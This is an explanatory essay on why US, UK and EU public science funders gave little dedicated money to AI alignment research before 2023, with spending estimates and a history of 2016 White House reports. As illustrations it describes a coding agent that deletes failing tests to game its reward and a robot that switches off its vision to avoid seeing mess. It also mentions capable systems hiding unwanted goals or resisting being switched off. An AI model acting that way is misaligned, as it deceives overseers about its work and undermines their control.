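# Why government science funders were slow to fund AI safety research before 2023

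## What alignment research is and how public research money is given out

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than any that exist today, pursue what their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety research, the wider effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Public agencies fund most academic research in the United States and Europe, largely through grant competitions. Before 2023, none of the main agencies had held a call, or grant competition, specifically for alignment research. They did fund a good deal of related work under labels such as trustworthy, robust or explainable AI. Why did these related fields get their own calls when alignment did not, and at what stage between a government's budget and a researcher's grant was alignment left out?

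### Two ways for an AI system to fail

An image classifier, a program that sorts photographs by what they show, may mistake a lorry for a bridge on a foggy road if it was trained on pictures taken in clear weather. Such a classifier lacks robustness, the ability to keep working when inputs differ from the training data or when someone has chosen them to mislead the system. Researchers have convenient ways to measure robustness. For example, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) applied 75 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The corruptions included noise, blur, digital damage and weather effects such as fog. Anyone with an existing classifier can run it on the corrupted pictures and count the mistakes.

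Suppose a programmer trains a software agent to repair code and rewards it according to the share of automatic tests that the code passes. The agent learns to delete the tests that fail, which earns it a perfect score but leaves the code as broken as before. It failed because the programmer rewarded the wrong thing by mistake, not because it met an unfamiliar situation or lacked skill. This is a failure of alignment, and a more capable agent could easily make it worse by finding shortcuts that the programmer would not notice.

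*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes the contrast as harms from incompetence versus harms from misdirected competence, and adds that fixing the first can worsen the second. Work that stops a language model from inventing facts makes it more reliable, but also more competent, and so it may be more dangerous if it has the wrong goals. It is unclear how often the two aims conflict, and plenty of robustness work surely does alignment no harm. For funding, it matters more that an agency can spend heavily on robustness to conditions like fog without funding any work on problems like the agent that deletes its tests.

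Funders use the broader label "trustworthy AI" for AI that is reliable, explainable, fair, private and secure. Robustness belongs under it, but it is less clear whether alignment does, because the label can be read narrowly or broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes all technical AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which would include alignment. Its glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and separates it from control, which means monitoring a finished system and stepping in when it misbehaves. But the document was written in 2026, after a decade of argument about these terms, so it is poor evidence of what an agency official meant by "trustworthy" in 2018.

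People also disagree about whether alignment is part of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that conforming to human intentions is only one of a system's requirements, and that a system can meet a well-meant specification and still hurt people. That is right, and a good reason not to treat "aligned" and "safe" as synonyms. It seems a weaker reason to exclude alignment from safety research, since a powerful system with unintended aims is a hazard by any definition.

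### The agencies

In the United States the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal supporter of basic research across science and engineering. Its mission begins with the words "to promote the progress of science", which leaves room for almost anything. It is also the largest federal source of AI grants. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, counted 19,459 such grants between 2017 and May 2023, of which NSF made about 8,800 and the Navy, in second place, about 2,300. (Their category combines AI with image processing, so it is a generous one.)

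The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense, describes its mission as creating "technological surprise for U.S. national security". It has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for US lawmakers, about 100 programme managers oversaw roughly $3 billion a year, mainly spent on contracts with companies, universities and other laboratories. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which was modelled on DARPA, supports high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies and passes the resulting technology to them to put into use. Both organisations require a subject to have a plausible military or intelligence use, which is a narrower requirement than NSF's.

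UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is made up of seven research councils, organised by discipline, along with Innovate UK, which backs businesses, and Research England, which supports universities. The most relevant council here is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which covers computer science. UKRI's *Our councils* gives the EPSRC's purpose as creating knowledge in engineering and the physical sciences for the benefit of society and the economy. British public money reaches academics by two routes. UKRI's *Our organisation* explains that the research councils give grants for particular projects, while Research England gives universities block grants for long-term support. A British academic could therefore have worked on alignment with block-grant support without appearing in any list of funded projects.

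The European Union pays for research through multi-year budgets called framework programmes. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020, and its successor, Horizon Europe, has about €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Framework programmes also fund the European Research Council (ERC), which began in 2007 and supports frontier research in any field. The ERC's *Facts and figures* puts its share of Horizon Europe at 17%, or €16 billion.

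### Three ways of giving money

In an open competition, researchers choose the subject. EPSRC's *Standard research* describes a scheme with no closing dates, no limit on the size or length of a grant and no constraint on the field, provided that most of the work falls within the council's remit. Applicants must also consider the portfolio of research that the council is trying to shape. EPSRC sends each proposal to at least three reviewers, and those with enough support usually go on to a panel that ranks them. The ERC set even fewer constraints under Horizon 2020. According to *Excellent Science* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, scientific excellence was its sole criterion and it had no predetermined priorities. Such schemes could fund alignment research without officials choosing it as a priority, but only if researchers proposed it and reviewers judged it excellent.

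In a thematic call, the agency chooses the subject before researchers propose projects. It sets aside a sum, fixes a deadline and invites proposals. NSF calls the document a solicitation, and its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the first dedicated US call in AI safety, is a typical example. Officials also set the themes in advance for most of the EU's framework money outside the ERC, and the European Commission publishes them in its *Horizon Europe work programmes*. The ERC Scientific Council (2024), which sets the ERC's strategy, contrasts its own method with these "traditional top-down approaches". A thematic call can bring people into a subject they would otherwise have left alone, because money is set aside for it and proposals compete only with others on that subject. Its weakness is that officials must first decide that the subject deserves a call.

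DARPA and IARPA build each programme around one person, the programme manager. DARPA managers generally serve three to five years and are expected to create something new. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* says that every programme begins with answers to eight questions, the Heilmeier Catechism, which are used to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The manager then plans the work, chooses the teams and can end a project that is going badly. Outside peer review is optional, but the head of the manager's office and the agency's director must agree to support a project. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* says that managers there must also design the tests that will show whether the research has worked. One persuaded manager can therefore open a field that no committee would have chosen, but there is no programme if none of the hundred or so managers takes an interest.

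The Congressional Research Service draws a sharp contrast with NSF, where the equivalent employee, the programme officer, usually inherits a programme, must consult a panel of outside researchers and selects projects mainly by the panel's rankings. NSF describes a slightly looser process, warning applicants that a full set of "excellent" ratings does not guarantee a grant and that a proposal can succeed without one. Its officers also weigh the balance of the portfolio, including whether an award would build capacity in a new and promising area, and they can award some small exploratory grants without outside review. So the rankings probably matter most, but an officer who wanted to fund some alignment research had ways to do it.

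### From an idea to a grant

In every funding scheme, someone has to decide the same six things before a researcher can spend any money, and any of those decisions can leave a subject unfunded.

1. Priority. Ministers, legislators and agency heads decide which fields deserve money. In Britain, UKRI submits a spending plan to its parent department, the Treasury makes recommendations, the Cabinet divides the money among departments, and UKRI then recommends how to share its part among the councils. A subject that nobody raises in these rounds has no budget of its own later.
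2. Programme. Agency staff turn the priority into something with a manager and a sum attached. A broad aim such as safe AI may come out of this step as reliable self-driving cars.
3. Call. Staff write the text that tells researchers what is in scope. A few words can admit alignment or shut it out.
4. Proposal. Researchers must notice the call, believe they have a chance and spend weeks writing.
5. Review. Outside experts rate the proposals. At NSF there are usually three to ten of them for each one, and the officer picks them for their standing in established fields, which is awkward for a subject that has few established experts.
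6. Award. The programme officer recommends, a division director approves and a grants officer signs. Good proposals still fail here when the money runs out.

Even when nothing goes wrong, an NSF grant takes about ten months from the announcement of a call to the award. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to apply, tries to answer them within six months, and generally makes the award about 30 days after that. Before the announcement, staff also need time to agree on a programme and write the call. Many applicants apply more than once. Lead researchers submit 2.3 proposals on average for every NSF award they receive, and in 2020 only 36% of newcomers won their first award at the first attempt.

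Newcomers matter here because they make up most of a young field. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that 61% of federal AI grant recipients had received more than one, and they suggest that earlier grants build a working relationship with the agency. But the figure across all fields was 70%, so AI was, if anything, easier to enter than the rest of federally funded science.

Anyone can search public calls and awards for the word "alignment". But NSF keeps its reviews confidential and does not release the names of people whose proposals it has declined, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether panels kept rejecting a subject or no one proposed it. The remedy would be more sympathetic reviewers in the first case and more applicants in the second.

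### What counts as slow

Whether public funders were slow depends on what counts as alignment research. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment. Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so a classifier that fails in fog is misaligned. By that definition, public agencies had been funding alignment research for years before 2023, and there is no delay to explain. Social judiciousness concerns systems that create or worsen undesirable social trends, such as policing software that reproduces the bias in its data. Much of the fairness research labelled "trustworthy AI" would qualify. Takeover avoidance concerns highly capable future systems that work towards effects nobody wanted and may conceal it. The earliest users of the phrase "AI alignment" had this third ideal in mind, and the case that funders were slow is strongest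 for it.

Measuring the delay also requires a starting date. The same paper traces the worry about machines taking control back to Alan Turing in 1951, but finds the phrase "AI alignment" only from around 2016. An agency could hardly have issued a call for proposals under that name much earlier, so the delay is closer to seven years than seventy, and any fair measure should allow for the year or more it takes to prepare and run a call.

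The absence of a dedicated call for alignment research also means different things at different agencies. NSF and EPSRC could have issued one and did not. At DARPA or IARPA, a single manager could have proposed a programme. The ERC's main grants had no predetermined subjects, so the lack of a call there is not a sign of neglect. The evidence has to come from which projects researchers proposed and which ones the ERC funded.

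## How much public money went to AI safety before 2023

In 2021 NSF probably spent between $34 million and $52 million on trustworthy AI in computer science alone. If AI safety means only the effort to keep highly capable systems under control, NSF's spending was probably a few million dollars at most, and the evidence for that figure is much weaker. The definition affects the total more than counting errors do, although those errors are large too.

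### NSF's computing grants

The most detailed count of grants is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington. NSF had published no breakdown of its own. The federation's analysts searched NSF's award database for grants that its computing directorate made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, using nine terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward). They searched broadly to avoid missing relevant grants, so many of the roughly 1,000 hits a year had little to do with AI. For each year they read 100 randomly chosen abstracts and sorted them by main purpose. Four categories made up trustworthy AI: robustness, interpretability (how a model reaches its outputs), fairness and privacy. Two more covered making AI more capable and applying it to other fields. The analysts set aside grants that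 were not about AI.

Trustworthy AI received an estimated 10% to 15% of the AI money each year, with no overall trend. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy's share grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. Including grants that had any of these subjects as a secondary interest raised the five-year share for trustworthy AI to about 18%.

The analysts had no category for alignment. The closest was "robustness/safety", which they defined mainly as work on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, though it also included projects that identify risks and ways systems can fail. They might have put a grant to study a coding agent that deletes its tests in that category, or under capabilities as an attempt to build a better coding agent.

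NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its budget request for 2023, reports that the computing directorate spent $344 million on AI in 2021, out of about $702 million across the foundation. Based on the shares above, trustworthy AI would have received $34 million to $52 million from that directorate, including about $21 million for robustness and $7 million for interpretability. The analysts did not sample the other half of NSF's AI money, which went through engineering, mathematics and other directorates.

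### Three grants out of fifty

Each year's percentages are based on a small number of grants. It is reasonable to assume that 50 of the 100 abstracts were about AI, because GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* put the number of new AI projects at about 500, half the number of search hits in a typical year. That figure covers all of NSF, so the computing directorate's own total may be lower. But Schoeberl and Dohmen, who defined AI more loosely, counted nearly 1,400 NSF AI grants a year.

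Among 50 grants, a 6% share is three grants. If the only source of error is the luck of the draw, and the grants are of equal size, the standard error of that share is

√(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. With 80 AI grants in the sample it would be 2.7 points, and with 30 it would be 4.3. A 95% confidence interval for three grants out of 50 runs from about 1% to 17%. Pooling the five years helps a good deal, since 15 grants out of 250 give a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval of about 3% to 10%. So robustness was very likely a real part of NSF's portfolio, but the figure for any single year means little.

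The finding of no trend is even weaker. If the true share of robustness research had doubled from 6% to 12% between two years, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points, almost as large as the change, so samples of this size would usually fail to detect it. Even the growth in privacy research may reflect only two or three extra grants in the sample. And if privacy really gained five points while the total stayed level, the other subjects together must have lost about as much, yet the analysts saw no decline in any of them. The most likely explanation is that the sample is too small to track individual subjects from year to year.

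Shares of money are less certain than shares of grants, because a few awards are very large. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, a call for large research centres, offered $24 million to $124 million for one to six institutes and about eight planning grants, or roughly $20 million per institute. In a hypothetical sample of 50 grants worth $500,000 each, three robustness grants would have 6% of the money. If a $20 million institute working on AI capabilities replaced one of the other grants, the total would rise from $25 million to $44.5 million, and robustness's share would fall to 3.4%.

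Sorting grants into categories adds an error that no formula captures. Toney and Probasco (2023) point out in *Who Cares About Trust?* that most papers deal with trustworthy AI only in part or in one application, and the same is surely true of grants. The sorters also saw only titles and abstracts, so they would have misclassified the grant of a researcher who cared about alignment but thought it wiser to write "reliability" in the abstract.

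### Money set aside for trustworthiness

NSF spent much more on trustworthy AI than it set aside for it in dedicated programmes. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that dedicated programmes received around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million that went to all of NSF's AI research. That probably overstates dedicated funding before 2023. The federation gave three examples of such programmes: Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and an institute for trustworthy AI. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems dates from 2023, and so does the institute, according to George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023). Budget figures from NITRD, the body that coordinates federal research on computing, show that NSF put $53.9 million into AI institutes of all kinds in 2022.

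If the estimate of $34 million to $52 million is about right, a good part of the trustworthy AI money must have come through general competitions. Researchers on robustness and privacy were winning grants without a dedicated call, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why alignment got little money. But alignment had few established experts to review proposals, while robustness and privacy had plenty.

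The number of federal AI grants did not grow either, even as language models became commercial products. Schoeberl and Dohmen, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that federal agencies made about 3,200 AI grants a year between 2017 and 2022. AI's share of all federal grants stayed at 8% to 9%, and its share of the money at about 8%. With a flat number of grants, more for alignment would have meant fewer for something else in AI, unless an agency took them from another field.

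Schoeberl and Dohmen did not divide AI grants by topic, so their data can't be used to calculate safety's share of grants across the government. Counting only NSF grants would leave out AI research funded by defence agencies. AI made up 13% of NSF's grants but 28% of the Navy's and more than 30% of DARPA's, and DARPA had large programmes on explanation and robustness.

### Counting papers

Counts of published papers offer a rough check on the grant figures. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET, trained a classifier to identify safety research in a very large collection of scholarly articles. ETO's *AI safety*, which has the latest data, lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives about 30,000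 articles between 2017 and 2022, before the first dedicated funding calls.

Subtracting one edition from another does not give a reliable figure for each year, because the editions are not comparable. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The latest edition has fewer American articles, even though it replaces an early year with a much busier recent one. ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations between the two editions, which may explain much of the difference.

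All these numbers depend on a deliberately broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes research on classifiers that fail in fog and agents that delete their tests, as well as on bias, explanation, monitoring and alignment with human intentions, but excludes most research on privacy. The main clusters ETO found for 2017 to 2022 included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from). ETO did not highlight alignment as a theme.

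Even so, safety made up only about 2% of AI research papers between 2018 and 2023. The corresponding NSF share, excluding privacy, is about 10%. The two are not strictly comparable, because the NSF figure is a share of money in American computer science, while the other is a share of papers from all countries, many of which apply AI to subjects such as medicine. But a fivefold gap makes it unlikely that NSF lagged behind researchers on trustworthy AI in general, and it seems, if anything, to have favoured the subject.

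Far fewer papers count as safety research under a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. It counted safety research on frontier models and misalignment separately from work on reliability, explanation and fairness. By this standard, 9 of 2,701 papers were about safety in 2019, and 48 of 4,998 in 2022. The total for 2019 through 2022 was 114 of about 16,000 papers, or 0.7%. By 2026 the share had reached 8.3%.

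Even 0.7% is too high for alignment proper, because adversarial robustness was the largest topic within it between 2020 and 2022. The figure also omits much early safety work, which appeared in workshops, reports and blog posts instead of at these conferences. The count does show that an NSF officer who judged the field by its most prestigious conferences would hardly have noticed alignment in 2019. Five of the nine safety papers that year had backing from a known safety organisation or funder.

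### Funders concerned with advanced AI

A narrow count of the money starts with funders whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Before 2023 nearly all of them were private. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, quotes two estimates. Seb Farquhar's, published in 2018, was $9.09 million for the whole field, and one from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was less than $50 million a year in 2019. The latter also covers work on catastrophic biological risks.

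The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which had given about $336 million to AI safety by the end of 2024. Public money for academics working on the same risks was probably around $1 million a year before the first dedicated funding calls. This is an informed guess, and it depends heavily on whose work is counted. The figure is about $220,000 a year for academics in effective altruism alone, the charitable movement from which much of the early interest in AI risk came, and can be as much as $64 million if related work by other academics is included.

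The low figures are plausible because philanthropists were paying for most of the well-known university groups. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley $11 million over five years. That is $2.2 million a year, about twice the best guess for annual public funding of all academic AI safety work.

### Leech's case that academia was already helping

Leech objected to narrow counts of this kind. He argued that academia is so large that even if only a small fraction of its research helps with the control of advanced AI, the total may rival the output of the dedicated safety community. Public funders pay for much of academic research, so if Leech is right, they were already supporting alignment work without intending to.

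His model starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimates what fraction of their work is relevant:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research that aims to increase capabilities, and S is the share that aims to make present systems safer. CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps present safety, and SL is the part of present safety work that carries over to advanced AI. Leech multiplies the field's size by SR and then cuts the result by 80%, assuming that work aimed at something else is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. He leaves out industry, the social sciences and the best-known academic safety centres to keep the estimate low.

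With made-up values of 90% for C, 2% for S, 2% for CS and 10% for SL, SR is 0.38%. That is about 340 people in a field of 90,000, or 68 after the discount. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full time. On these values, academia's by-product would be about as large as the dedicated field. But the result is proportional to SL, which nobody has measured, and lowering SL from 10% to 1% would reduce the 68 researchers to 7. Leech was highly confident that academia's contribution was notable but had low confidence in his numbers.

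Several people who replied to Leech thought the discount too small. One of them, Buck, gave about 30% weight to the view that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. Buck thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems. He put the safety community's share of the useful work at about 70%. That is still fairly close to Leech's conclusion, because the ratio is little more than two to one and Leech had claimed only that the two contributions were of the same order of magnitude.

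Buck had a better point about Leech's examples. Leech had listed nine useful ideas from academia, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Buck said that two pieces of work from the safety community in 2019 alone seemed more significant than any of these. That counts against a model in which academia produces about as much as the safety community. Leech replied that he had happened across the nine and that a proper search would find more. That may be true, but no one in the exchange had done the search.

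Another commenter, Vojta, was unsure whether ignorance of the larger risk makes a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful. In the worked example, a 98% discount again leaves about 7 researchers. Ben Todd objected that almost every cause gets indirect help from neighbouring fields, so AI safety is not special in this respect. Another reply compared AI safety to animal welfare, which nobody would call well funded just because universities employ many zoologists.

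Dan, who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology, gave the reply most relevant to grants. Dan thought that over 90% of research on explainable AI did very little to show how models work inside, because its main goal was to increase users' trust. If the same held for NSF's interpretability grants, at most $700,000 of the $7 million a year went to work that could help with alignment. Dan also observed that companies had strong commercial reasons to fix robustness themselves, because hospitals would not buy a system that failed on an image taken at an odd angle. Robustness was therefore a doubtful use of scarce public money, though it received more than any other part of trustworthy AI.

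Leech later judged that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound. That seems fair for research that happened to help with safety, but the argument is weaker evidence of what agencies chose to fund. Leech mentions Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which was working on many of the relevant topics without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. A grant to such a centre may well have helped, but it would not show that the funder had considered the alignment problem and decided to fund work on it.

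### From definitions to dollars

Spending on robustness is the best guide to spending on alignment in the sense of task reliability, which means getting systems to do what people want. Applying the pooled interval for robustness, 3% to 10%, to the computing directorate's 2021 budget gives $10 million to $34 million a year. The closest matches for social judiciousness, which means avoiding harmful social effects, are fairness research, at about $7 million a year, and some of the privacy research.

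There are only indirect estimates of public spending on takeover avoidance. One is the guess of $1 million a year for publicly funded academics. The other applies the 0.7% share of conference papers to NSF's $344 million, which gives $2.4 million, on the doubtful assumption that NSF's grants had the same mix of subjects as the papers. Neither estimate is very reliable on its own, but both are well below the low end of the range for robustness.

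A better estimate would take little work, because the Federation of American Scientists published its sample with the category it had given each grant. Anyone could reread the AI abstracts and look for alignment research, including work that went by another name. If there were 250 AI abstracts and none qualified, the true share of grants would very probably be below 1.2%. For grants of average size, 1.2% would be about $4 million a year.

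## How US research priorities named value alignment in 2016 and then passed over it

In October 2016 the US government published a document that named alignment as a priority for publicly funded AI research. This was the first of six decisions between a government's priorities and a researcher's grant, and alignment seems to have got no further. No agency appears to have started a programme on it over the next six years, though agencies did start programmes on other subjects in the document.

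### Two sentences in a national plan

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was the first plan of its kind. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Those agencies were then spending about $1.1 billion a year on unclassified AI research. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies, on safety and security, recommends more investment under five headings: explanation, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

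There are only two sentences under the last heading. They start from the possibility that AI systems will one day rewrite much of their own software, which the authors call "recursive self-improvement", and ask for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe:

- Self-monitoring: designs that check whether a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals.
- Confinement: ways to keep a system from getting out while people are evaluating it.
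- Value learning: methods by which a system infers what its users value or intend.
- Stable values: value frameworks that provably resist change when a system modifies itself.

This is alignment in the sense of avoiding an AI takeover. A footnote shows that the strategy's drafters also knew the literature. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues from Google and elsewhere that turned worries about AI accidents into practical research questions, and a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from human-level AI.

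Elsewhere, the strategy lists "goal misspecification" as a general source of danger, meaning that the goals programmed into a system may differ from the ones the programmer intended. The coding agent that deletes its tests fails in this way, even though it does not improve itself. But none of the five headings deals with the problem directly. The strategy puts value learning, the most obvious remedy, in the paragraph on self-modifying systems, which makes a present problem look distant.

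Officials who could act on the plan's advice helped write it. Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, and Lynne Parker, who ran the NSF division that covers AI, co-chaired the task force that drafted it, and John Launchbury of DARPA was a member. So ignorance of alignment cannot explain why the agencies had no programme for it.

However, according to its covering letter, the plan does not set research agendas for individual agencies, which would keep following priorities that suited their own missions and budgets. James Kurose, one of the letter's two signatories, headed NSF's computing directorate, which could have funded alignment research itself. The plan ends by recommending that agencies coordinate their AI research and that they study the supply of AI researchers. The first recommendation allows that new funding programmes "may need to be established", but it does not name a subject,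 a sum or an agency.

### "Little impact on current policy"

The plan came out alongside another report from the council, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which got more press, as CRA (2016), the Computing Research Association, noted. In this companion report the council's Committee on Technology gave its view of superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability. It thought that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The argument runs as follows:

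1. AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for it is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
3. So the right policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified.

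This is fairly convincing as an argument about regulation. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the risks of superintelligence, advised the White House against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI.

It is much weaker as an argument about research budgets. Suppose that a dollar of alignment research is worth *B* if the fears are justified and *b* if they are not, and that the same dollar spent on other AI research is worth *c*. If *p* is the probability that the fears are justified, an agency should pay for alignment research when

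*pB* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *c*.

The committee's conclusion holds when *b* and *B* are both greater than *c*, or both smaller, because *p* then doesn't affect the decision. Research on self-driving cars that fail in fog may well be worth funding in either case. But value frameworks that survive self-modification are of almost no use unless self-modifying systems arrive, so *b* is close to zero. If *B* is 20 times *c*, the agency should fund the work only if *p* is above 5%. These numbers are invented, but the right budget for this kind of research depends on how seriously the agency takes the fears.

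The committee partly conceded this in its second step, which asked for research on managing longer-term capabilities. That was the part of its advice that would have required new spending on alignment, and agencies could easily drop it while believing they were following the rest.

The first step does not justify waiting either. Researchers had told the White House that major advances in computing take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The companion report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. If alignment methods took 15 years to mature, they would have to work in the laboratory by 2025 to be ready by 2040. If the research took five years, grants would have to start in 2020, and an agency would have to announce its call for proposals by about 2019. An agency that accepted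 "at least decades" should therefore have started planning soon after the report came out.

Both figures are rough. The committee called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, with reason, since most of the 95 past forecasts in a review it cited had put human-level AI within the next 20 years. The 15-year lag may also have been too long for AI. According to the same report, the best error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. If safety methods could mature that quickly, agencies could wait longer to fund them, but such rapid progress was also a reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

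The committee instead recommended that officials watch for warning signs by tracking and reporting on milestones in AI. President Obama similarly said in an interview at the time that later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". This works only if the warning comes early enough to complete the research. Researchers suggested transfer learning as one milestone, in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models could do all of this by the end of 2022, so officials did not get fifteen years of warning. The first dedicated US call for AI safety research came only months later.

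A week before the two reports came out, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that governments could and should tackle both near and distant risks rather than choose between them.

### What the White House heard

Officials had spent the summer of 2016 gathering advice. In June the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on safety and control. The university's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), explains that the interest arose because many technical leaders believed the main limit on using AI was people's confidence in its safety. Its example was a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. In this view, safety was a condition for getting the benefits of AI, and robustness was the natural subject to fund.

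The workshop did not leave alignment out, though. The speakers in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) include Amodei and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, as well as officials from DARPA, NSF and IARPA, whose director invited research proposals. Several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the committee quoted its list of five problems at length in the companion report. The paper's example is a cleaning robot:

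- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but cannot keep asking people which is which.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping, and must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
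- Distributional shift: habits the robot learned on a factory floor are dangerous in an office.

Agencies were already funding research on distributional shift, which is a robustness problem. Reward hacking is an alignment problem, and it already occurred in 2016 systems, so an agency that cared only about present risks could have called for proposals on it without taking a position on superintelligence. The committee, however, described the five problems together as the challenge of giving machines common sense, and so treated pursuing the wrong goal as a lack of ability. That description fits a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but more common sense might simply make a robot better at hiding a mess it was meant to clean up.

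The White House also asked for public comments and received 161. MIRI collected extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It picked passages on safety and the long term, so the extracts show what some respondents thought but not how common each opinion was.

The two main professional societies dismissed superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical of it, and complained that famous people from other fields had misled the public. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) said superintelligence was decades away and might never come. Officials who followed the usual practice of asking a field's recognised experts would have concluded that this was a fringe worry.

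AAAI still called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, with research funding. It added that systems making critical decisions must act on values aligned with those of their users and society, and that nobody yet knew how to build such values into machines. This was close to a request for alignment research, even though AAAI had just dismissed the usual reason for it.

Others asked for money more directly. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wrote that in the very long term AI systems would have to understand and share their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers deal with the problem early instead of reacting after serious harm. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence* had been criticised by AAAI, offered four "shovel ready" topics: scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning and interruptibility, which means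 building systems that do not resist being switched off. The Future of Life Institute argued that commercial success was paying for more and more AI research but leaving too little for safety. That argument should have carried weight, because the strategic plan was supposed to favour areas that industry was unlikely to fund.

The committee took up AAAI's idea of a safety engineering discipline but not its request that the government fund one. Instead, in its nineteenth recommendation, it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and "their professional societies", which included AAAI, to work together towards a mature field of safety engineering. The committee also recommended that the government prioritize basic and long-term AI research, on the grounds that companies would not pay for it, but it did not mention safety there.

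In response to the reports, MIRI called the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable, and it highlighted the sentence about investing in research on longer-term challenges. Nobody at MIRI seems to have read the reports as a rejection, and in October 2016 it was still sensible to expect some money to follow.

### Fear of a backlash

One attendee of the June workshop published notes that suggest another motive. According to the notes, the researchers and officials were anxious to prevent near-term accidents partly because an accident would frighten the public, and public fear would deprive AI research of funding and society of the benefits. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, reportedly warned that accidents could freeze research, and spoke of the next one to two years. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI to genetically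 modified crops, which European farmers never adopted widely because the public turned against them. The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought up superintelligence.

This account comes from one attendee, who took the long-term risks of AI seriously and was surprised that almost nobody else there did. In an audience of 70 to 100, the attendee talked with about a dozen people from outside the organisations devoted to such risks, and chose to record the points most relevant to controlling advanced AI. The attendee also noted that the participants cared about safety for its own sake. Moore, who gave the clearest warning about research funding, ran a computer science school, not a funding agency.

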